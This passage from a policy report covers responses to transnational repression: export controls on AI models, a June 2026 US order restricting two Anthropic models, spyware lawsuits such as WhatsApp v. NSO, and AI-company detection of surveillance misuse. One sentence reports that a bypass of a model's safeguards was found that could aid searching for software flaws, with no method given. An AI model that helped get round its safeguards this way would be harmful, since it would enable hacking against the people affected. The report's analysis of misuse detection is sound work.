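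Control lists cannot easily describe a general-purpose model, because each surveillance entry names a specific function, such as extracting data from a locked phone, while Claude reads, writes and programs. The bureau used the same product that a student might use to summarise the news. The US came closest to listing such models in January 2025, with a rule that covered the weights of the most advanced ones. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and someone who has them can run it anywhere. The rule did not cover use over the internet, and the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

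An American catch-all fits the case better, at least in principle. The Commerce Department can tell a company that it needs a licence for any item at risk of reaching military intelligence bodies in countries such as China and Russia. But a local state security bureau is a civilian body and might not qualify. Britain's military catch-all would suit the case better, since it covers China's police and security services. Britain also considers where the user is when software stays on a server. The British rule does not apply, though, because the company is American.

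A company that hosts a chatbot can see every request, whereas a company that ships software abroad cannot see how it is used. In two of the three linked Chinese cases, Anthropic saw the same VPN exit point, a clue that no licensing officer would have had. It used what it saw to enforce its own terms of service. Under the US government's long-standing view of remote access, there was no export, so the bureau broke no licensing rule.

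### The June 2026 order

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government did restrict foreign access to some AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply.

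The government was concerned about hacking. It believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards that would have let users search for flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip equipment about specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

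Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter, a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and the rule on military intelligence users, but doubts that they extend that far. The military intelligence rule is limited to particular countries, and the department had never before treated access to a model as an export. The Remote Access Security Act also weakens the department's position, since Congress would hardly need to grant a power that officials already had. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise describes the order as extending laws on technology transfers to the mere use of a model.

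Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the Commerce Department's statutory authority. The department soon dropped the controls, so the court may never need to decide that question.

On 26 June Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls at the end of the month, and Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks and to cooperate with the government.

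The order would not have stopped the surveillance that Anthropic later disclosed. It covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the people doing the surveillance used the company's weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Summarising a Telegram group or drafting a dossier does not take the strongest model available. Controls based on a model's capability will tend to miss this kind of use.

The order also showed how blunt a nationality rule is when a company has hundreds of millions of customers. Anthropic could not tell foreign nationals from Americans at short notice, so it shut out both. A permanent rule would require companies to check identities. Most exiles are foreign nationals too, so an Iranian journalist in Berlin would have needed the same licence as an officer in Tehran.

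### Models that anyone can download

The local model that writes dossiers on the Malian consultant's platform is presumably open-weight, and export controls do little to restrict such models. The notes to the Wassenaar list exempt software in the public domain, and the American rule of January 2025 excluded models with published weights. A developer who posts a model online does not choose its users or learn who they are, so a licensing authority would have no buyer to assess.

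The consultant's platform comes close to the list's description of police software for analysing communications, because it analyses calls and messages. An EU company would probably have needed a licence to send the finished system to Bamako. The consultant built it there, so nobody exported it.

Some imports may still have needed a licence. According to the Council of the European Union's guidelines, mass interception depends on specific parts, such as specialised chips that process many communications at once, even when the rest of the system is general-purpose technology. Anthropic did not report where the Malian agency got its hardware. These parts may be the only thing such a project still has to import, and customs officers can inspect them because they are physical goods. Controls on these parts would not help with a system that only reads public posts, which can run on ordinary computers.

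The Chinese teams whose status reports OpenAI read had even less need of imports, since they had reportedly tried out Chinese open-weight models. American and European authorities have no export to license when a Chinese police unit runs a Chinese model on a computer in China.

Governments could in principle control open-weight models by restricting their release. A restriction strong enough to keep a translation model from a security service would also keep it from everyone else, including researchers who look for spyware and exile groups that translate news from home. It would also have to bind Chinese developers, who answer to a government responsible for more recorded cases of transnational repression than any other.

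### What Chinese companies sell abroad

In September 2025, journalists and researchers published findings from more than 100,000 leaked documents belonging to Geedge Networks, a Chinese company. The files showed that Geedge had supplied governments, including those of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, with systems for inspecting and blocking internet traffic. Similar tools have been on the EU's control list since 2014, so an EU vendor might well have needed licences for the same deals, but China has not adopted that list.

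The leak also showed how little outsiders knew. When SIPRI mapped the industry in August 2025, it found no company in China making network surveillance systems, although Geedge already had customers in several countries. SIPRI did warn that sources on China were thin.

In Pakistan, Amnesty International found that technology from the Chinese company Geedge had replaced equipment made by Sandvine, a Canadian company that the US later blacklisted. Amnesty dated the change to 2023, before the blacklisting, so the blacklisting cannot have caused it, but the case shows that a government can replace a Western supplier with a Chinese one. According to Amnesty, the new system also contained parts from American and French companies. Their governments could have controlled those parts if officials had known where they were going.

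These systems monitor the buyer's own network, so they cannot follow an exile in Paris. They could, however, show who in the home country visits an exile newspaper's website or tries to get around a block on it, and so help police find the exile's contacts.

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added the Chinese face recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, among others, to its Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. It added CloudWalk in 2020. The listings do not limit what these companies sell or to whom, and SenseTime and CloudWalk have still done well in NIST's tests despite losing American supplies.

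### Should governments control AI by its end use?

Since lists cannot describe a general-purpose model, some governments and campaigners prefer to control exports according to how the buyer will use them. Article 5 works this way. Britain's military catch-all and the American proposal on foreign security users apply a related method, based only on who the buyer is.

The main argument for catch-all controls is that the danger of a tool can depend on its customer. A bank and a secret police force may use the same face search program. Control lists also change slowly. SIPRI thinks the EU's catch-all, Article 5, could pick out risky exports of truly dual-use tools without requiring licences for the whole trade. Britain's experience partly supports this. Its own catch-all has caught surveillance exports while Article 5 has apparently gone unused, probably because officials can establish who a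 buyer is more easily than what the buyer intends.

Industry objects that exporters cannot predict misuse. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the guidelines to state that laptops, servers and similar general-purpose items are outside the control. The objection is reasonable for a company selling thousands of servers through distributors. It is much less convincing for a company selling face search to an interior ministry. That company negotiates the contract, installs the system and trains the officers, so it knows its customer and usually knows why the customer is buying.

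Controls based on the buyer can also be unfair, because they treat a whole police force as suspect. Chinese police look for missing children as well as dissidents. Buyers who are refused may turn to Geedge or CloudWalk, and the exporting country loses the sale and any influence that came with it. But a refusal can still delay the buyer and raise its costs, and it keeps companies in the refusing country from helping to pursue exiles.

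The June 2026 order strengthened another objection, that officials could abuse the power a catch-all gives them. An official who can cut off a model over hacking risk could also do so to punish a company or please a foreign government. A catch-all works through private letters, so the public may never learn why a company received one. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. The administration instead reportedly completed a framework for frontier models in early August and did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes the framework as voluntary "in name only".

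These arguments lead to different conclusions depending on how many customers the seller has. A surveillance vendor may have a few dozen, all of them government agencies, and someone at the vendor has met each buyer. An authority can reasonably ask the vendor to get a licence for each customer. Controls by end use or end user are worth extending for this part of the market, which includes platforms like S2T's. The EU could start by lowering the standard of knowledge in Article 5 to "grounds for suspecting" in every member state.

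Licensing each user makes no sense for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. The bureau in China would not have applied for a licence, and the Malian consultant could have truthfully described himself as a software developer. Only the AI company's own monitoring caught either of them, but monitoring can also put exiles at risk. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to catch people who get around Fable's safeguards. Exiles use chatbots to write letters to immigration offices or translate what a relative has sent, and those records would be valuable to the governments they fled.

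## Lawsuits, platform enforcement and protection by host countries

Export controls depend on officials predicting how a buyer will behave. Courts, technology companies and police in the countries where exiles live can respond to what a government has done, whether or not it imported a controlled product. They mostly act when a government hacks a device or pressures someone. AI companies can also see some of the analysis that governments do between those two steps. These responses do little against tracking through phone networks, advertising data or face search, because the person being tracked rarely finds out.

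### WhatsApp against NSO

WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, sued NSO Group in October 2019 over Pegasus attacks on about 1,400 of its users. NSO replied that it had acted for governments and shared their immunity from lawsuits. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2021, and the US Supreme Court dismissed NSO's appeal in January 2023, according to Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp's Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*.

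In late 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that NSO had broken federal and Californian computer-crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. Her *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025) summarises the evidence. NSO had studied WhatsApp's code, built a modified version of the app and used it to send Pegasus through WhatsApp's servers. It repeatedly redesigned its software to get around WhatsApp's security fixes.

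A jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages against NSO. In October 2025 Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, as MLex's *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case* (2025) reported. That is nine times the compensation, about the highest ratio that American courts normally allow. The final judgment of $4,447,190 is roughly $3,200 for each phone targeted, which is unlikely to deter a company whose customers pay millions.

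The injunction is a greater threat to NSO, because it permanently bars the company from targeting WhatsApp or its users. NSO told the court that such an order could force it out of business. It has appealed the rulings on liability, damages and the injunction, and the Knight Institute filed a brief in that appeal in May 2026 (Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026). Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal (Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*, 2025).

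Enforcing the injunction has proved difficult. In June 2026 Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt over new attempts to trick WhatsApp users into clicking malicious links (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026). *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the evidence came from one Meta investigator, who had found 23 new accounts with technical traits that Meta associates with NSO's testing. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he had found them, because spyware companies could use the information to hide. In October Hamilton denied the request, ruling that the evidence was not clear and convincing. Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 for fear of exposing security information.

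Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would "lead to complete impunity for the spyware industry". She is right about the danger, but a court can hardly punish a company on evidence it cannot challenge. Letting a few outside experts examine the methods under seal might satisfy both concerns.

The case also protects exiles less than its fame suggests. Hamilton kept the targets' identities and occupations out of the damages trial, and when she considered the injunction, she treated them as 1,400 unknown people. The injury she recognised was to WhatsApp, which could not deliver the privacy it promised its users. The injunction therefore protects exiles only as WhatsApp users, and a spyware operator can still try another way into their phones.

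People whose phones NSO's customers hacked have had a harder time in American courts. A group of Salvadoran journalists sued NSO in California, but the trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that another country's courts were better placed to hear it. The Ninth Circuit set that decision aside in *Dada v. NSO Group Technologies Ltd* (2025), with one judge dissenting, and told the trial court to reconsider. Most of the hacking happened while the journalists were working in El Salvador, but the result will also affect whether people hacked in exile can sue a foreign vendor in the United States.

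### Where does a hack take place?

Suing the government behind an attack is difficult because of state immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally do not try another state. Many countries make an exception for injuries that a foreign state causes on their soil. This exception is easy to apply when an agent assaults someone in the street, but much harder when an officer in one country hacks a computer in another.

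The leading American case is Kidane v. Ethiopia. "Kidane" was the pseudonym of an Ethiopian-born US citizen in Maryland who found FinSpy, FinFisher's spyware, on his computer and sued the Ethiopian government. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that Ethiopia was immune, reasoning that the entire wrongful act had to take place in the United States and that Ethiopia had formed the intent to spy and sent the spyware from abroad. Under this rule a government can avoid liability by keeping its operators at home.

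British courts have ruled the other way. Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, two Bahraini activists living in Britain, allege that Bahrain's agents infected their computers with FinSpy from about September 2011. They sued in 2020, and Bahrain claimed immunity. On 27 July 2026 the UK Supreme Court rejected the immunity claim by three votes to two in *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026).

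British law removes immunity for personal injury "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom". The majority read this to mean that one significant act in Britain is enough, even if other acts took place elsewhere. They held that hacking a computer in Britain from abroad is an act in Britain, just as a foreign state would infringe British sovereignty by setting off an explosion in Britain with a drone controlled from abroad.

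Lord Leggatt, dissenting, argued that an agent who types commands in Bahrain acts in Bahrain, even if the commands switch on a camera in London. He added that international law allows the exception only when the agent is present in the country, and that no state had ever applied it more widely.

The majority is more convincing about consequences. If Leggatt were right, a state that sent an assassin to London could be sued there, while one that killed the same person with a remotely controlled drone could not. His point about international law is harder to dismiss, because the majority found only a "reasonable basis" for its view and did not settle the question. Other countries could now adopt the same rule and allow lawsuits against Britain, whose own intelligence agencies spy on people abroad.

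| Case | Court | Where the spying took place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidane v. Ethiopia | US appeals court, 2017 | Partly abroad | Ethiopia immune |
| Al-Masarir v. Saudi Arabia | High Court, London, 2022 and 2026 | At least partly in Britain | £3,025,662.83 in damages |
| Bahrain v. Shehabi | UK Supreme Court, 2026 | In Britain, where the computers were | Bahrain not immune, case goes to trial |
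| Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom | European Court of Human Rights, 2023 | In Britain, where the agencies worked | Britain responsible for spying on people abroad |

The European court was deciding whether human rights law covers foreigners under surveillance, not whether a state is immune. Even so, Anstis, Krapiva and Pundyk (2026), in *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States*, find its reasoning hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's. The European court treated the surveillance as happening where the spies were, while the Supreme Court treated it as happening where the targets were, and each reading happened to help the victims in that case.

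### What a victim can win

Ghanem al-Masarir sued Saudi Arabia over the hacking of two phones in June 2018 and an assault in London that August, according to the High Court of Justice's *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026). The judge also held Saudi Arabia or its agents responsible for a wider campaign of intimidation, which included about 10,000 complaints to Twitter about his account in a single day.

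Saudi Arabia lost its immunity argument in 2022 and dropped out of the case at the end of 2023, having ignored orders to pay £330,000 towards al-Masarir's costs. It was therefore absent from the hearing that led to the January 2026 judgment. The judge still required evidence for the allegations, but that evidence has not faced a determined defence. He expected al-Masarir to have to pursue the award in another country. Leigh Day (2026), the law firm that represented al-Masarir, announced the exact amount.

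Few exiles could expect damages that large. Anstis and colleagues report that about £100,000 was for psychiatric injury and more than £2.5 million was for lost earnings, because depression had ended the claimant's lucrative career on YouTube. This exception covers only death, personal injury and damage to physical property, so someone who has lost only their privacy cannot sue a foreign state under it.

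The reasoning in Shehabi also depends on something happening to a device in Britain, so it probably does not help when a government, working from abroad, matches a marcher's face against its own passport photographs or uses a language model to turn an activist's public posts into a dossier. A foreign operator's request to a British phone network for someone's location is a closer case, but no court has ruled on it.

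Shehabi and Mohammed must now prove that Bahrain hacked them and that this made them ill, which the Supreme Court only assumed. At least four other British claims, against Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda, are pending. Anstis and colleagues expect the ruling to make such cases quicker and cheaper, since the argument over immunity alone took six years in Shehabi. They also hope it will have some deterrent effect. Saudi Arabia's behaviour suggests that a government may stop taking part in a case, although a public finding against it still has some value.

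### Warnings from technology companies

Apple and Google warn users of state-backed attempts to get into their devices or accounts, but usually too late to prevent them. The warnings are mainly useful because they prompt people to have their phones examined, as Galina Timchenko did, which can produce the evidence needed for a lawsuit.

AI companies see the later step of analysis, but the people in the files are usually not their customers. A Uyghur shopkeeper in Syria, for example, may never have had an Anthropic account. In their commentary on Anthropic's misuse cases, Pundyk and colleagues therefore propose warning whole communities, in languages and formats their members can understand. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* summarises this proposal and a related one, that companies treat transnational repression as a threat category separate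 from domestic surveillance and influence operations.

Warnings can also do harm. Al-Masarir, Shehabi and Mohammed attribute their psychiatric injuries to learning that someone had spied on them. A vague announcement that "Uyghurs in Turkey" are under surveillance would frighten thousands of people without telling them what to do. Companies could reduce this risk by working with exile organisations and saying what kind of information the operators had collected.

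The researchers also want companies to keep detailed records of such incidents, including evidence of who was responsible. The Chinese version of the summary, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), explains that cases in which digital repression led to physical harm have already resulted in civil suits and criminal investigations. What companies may keep depends on local law and remains in dispute. None of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI had publicly answered the proposals by 8 November.

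### Do account bans help?

The usual objection to account bans is that they come too late, and Anthropic's cases partly support it. Mali's surveillance system survived the ban on its designer, and the Chinese office that profiled religious figures was already producing files in large numbers. But Anthropic caught the S2T platform at the pilot stage.

Banned users can also move to another company's model or run one themselves, as some users banned by Anthropic did. That weakens a ban more than it weakens a warning or a published report, because the company still has what it learned about the users' targets and methods. That information may well be more useful to exiles than the ban itself.

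Detecting these users earlier is difficult because each request can look ordinary. Pundyk and colleagues suggest that companies stop relying on obvious words and look for users who combine monitoring social media, working out locations, profiling people's weaknesses and inferring their politics. This is a sensible answer to users who split a project into harmless-looking tasks, but it works less well against those who also split it between several accounts or companies.

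The combination would also occur in legitimate work. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100 million users work on such operations, and its system catches 80% of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users. It would flag 800 of the 1,000 and about 10,000 others, so only 7% of the flags would be correct. These figures are invented, but face search has the same problem with crowds. The wrongly flagged users would probably include journalists and exile groups, who map officials' networks and work out where videos were filmed.

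To clear those users, employees of an American company would have to read their conversations and see the private work of the people the system is supposed to protect. A government could also try to obtain the records by hacking or legal demands. Companies can reduce these risks by sending only the strongest combinations to human reviewers and by keeping long-term evidence only on accounts they have banned. Nobody has published figures on how well such a system performs.

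### Criminal law in host countries

Prosecutors can sometimes use existing offences against transnational repression. The Congressional Research Service notes that American prosecutors have charged people with stalking, bribery, conspiracy to kidnap or murder, and acting as illegal foreign agents. In October 2025 two leaders of a Russian criminal group were sentenced to 25 years each for plotting to murder Masih Alinejad on Iran's behalf. In February 2026 an Indian man pleaded guilty to plotting to assassinate an American citizen in New York. In Britain, the two men who spied on Hong Kong dissidents were convicted of assisting a foreign intelligence service, which Parliament made an offence in 2023.

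These cases reach the people who carry out the last step, if they are in the country or another state will extradite them. They seldom reach officers working in Tehran or Beijing. Success also depends on politics. President Trump pardoned Michael McMahon, one of the few people convicted in the United States of helping China pursue someone.

Some American lawmakers want specific offences, and several proposals have advanced or failed since 2025.

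| Measure | What it would do or does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 1349 | Creates offences of transnational repression and unauthorised enforcement of foreign law, and requires police training | Signed by the governor |
| California SB 509 | Would have required the state to develop training on transnational repression | Vetoed in October 2025, veto sustained in March 2026 |
| Schiff–Curtis bill | Would create the first federal definition of these crimes and raise penalties | Introduced in July 2026 |
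| Transnational Repression Policy Act | Would require a federal strategy, police training and outreach by the Justice Department | Pending in July 2026 |

The Texas law applies to more of the people involved in transnational repression than an ordinary assault charge does. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, it bars foreign agents from monitoring people for breaking another country's laws unless they have state or federal approval. That could cover investigators who watch an exile's house, although prosecutors would still need to establish who had hired them. The law also ordered a study of the threat by March 2026. State legislatures have increasingly acted on transnational repression, according to *State-Level Legislation on Transnational Repression in the United States* (Vaughan, Bromund and Rawls, 2026).

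California's bill to require police training on transnational repression passed both houses in September 2025 with no votes against it (LegiScan's *CA SB509*). California Insider's *Bill to Require Transnational Repression Training for Law Enforcement Passes California Legislature* put the estimated cost at about $905,000. A coalition of opponents feared that police would dismiss Hindu Americans as "proxies" of the Indian government, and complained that the bill did not say who would help design the training. That was a fair criticism, since badly designed training could teach officers to distrust a whole community, but it was a better reason to write the bill more carefully than to leave officers untrained.

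The US government has reduced some of its capacity to counter foreign interference. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, reported that the administration had closed a federal task force on foreign influence and the State Department's Global Engagement Center. Both dealt mainly with influence campaigns, so exiles may have lost less protection than one might assume from their names. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the government reportedly ended some foreign aid projects on transnational repression. In July 2026 the State Department invited proposals for new research on transnational repression.

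An older and stronger law, passed in 1981, bars American arms sales to any country that the president finds to be engaged in a consistent pattern of intimidating or harassing people in the United States. By October 2023 no president had made such a finding. Unlike export licensing for spyware, the ban would be a response to the harassment or intimidation itself, however the foreign government had tracked its target.

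International cooperation is at an early stage. In June 2025 the leaders of the G7 democracies promised a joint framework for responding to transnational repression. CFR's *Democracies are scrambling to respond as transnational repression worsens* judges that democracies are doing more than two or three years ago, but unevenly. Canada has conflicting aims. Citizen Lab's *Transnational Repression in the Age of Upheaval* (2026) argues that Ottawa's pursuit of closer ties with autocracies puts diaspora members at risk.

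Prosecuting new offences also depends on victims coming forward. Since February 2022, the FBI's website has explained how to report transnational repression. Yet in the Human Rights Foundation's *Protecting EU-based youth activists and diaspora communities from China's transnational repression*, young activists in Europe described being watched or pressured, or fearing it, and few had formally reported a case. They were a small group drawn from workshops, but their accounts fit what victims told Deibert's team about police who could not identify an attacker.

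### Asylum

Asylum can prevent a host country from handing someone over to a government that is tracking them, though it does not stop the tracking. This protection matters because host-country officials helped in most of the physical incidents of transnational repression that Freedom House has recorded.

Britain granted al-Masarir asylum in October 2018. The tribunal reasoned that the Saudi authorities must have known who he was, because he was an internationally known critic with a large following. That reasoning helps a famous satirist more than someone who attended two marches and whose name appears only in a file that a language model compiled. A threat notice, or a record that an AI company had kept, could help such a person show that their government was interested in them, which is another argument for the proposals on warnings and evidence.

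Host countries' migration policies can undo the protection. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress examine whether American immigration policies could make transnational repression easier. It also raises the idea of sanctioning officials in host countries who help foreign governments. The United States took a step in that direction in March 2025, when it imposed visa restrictions on current and former Thai officials over the forced return of the 40 Uyghurs the month before.
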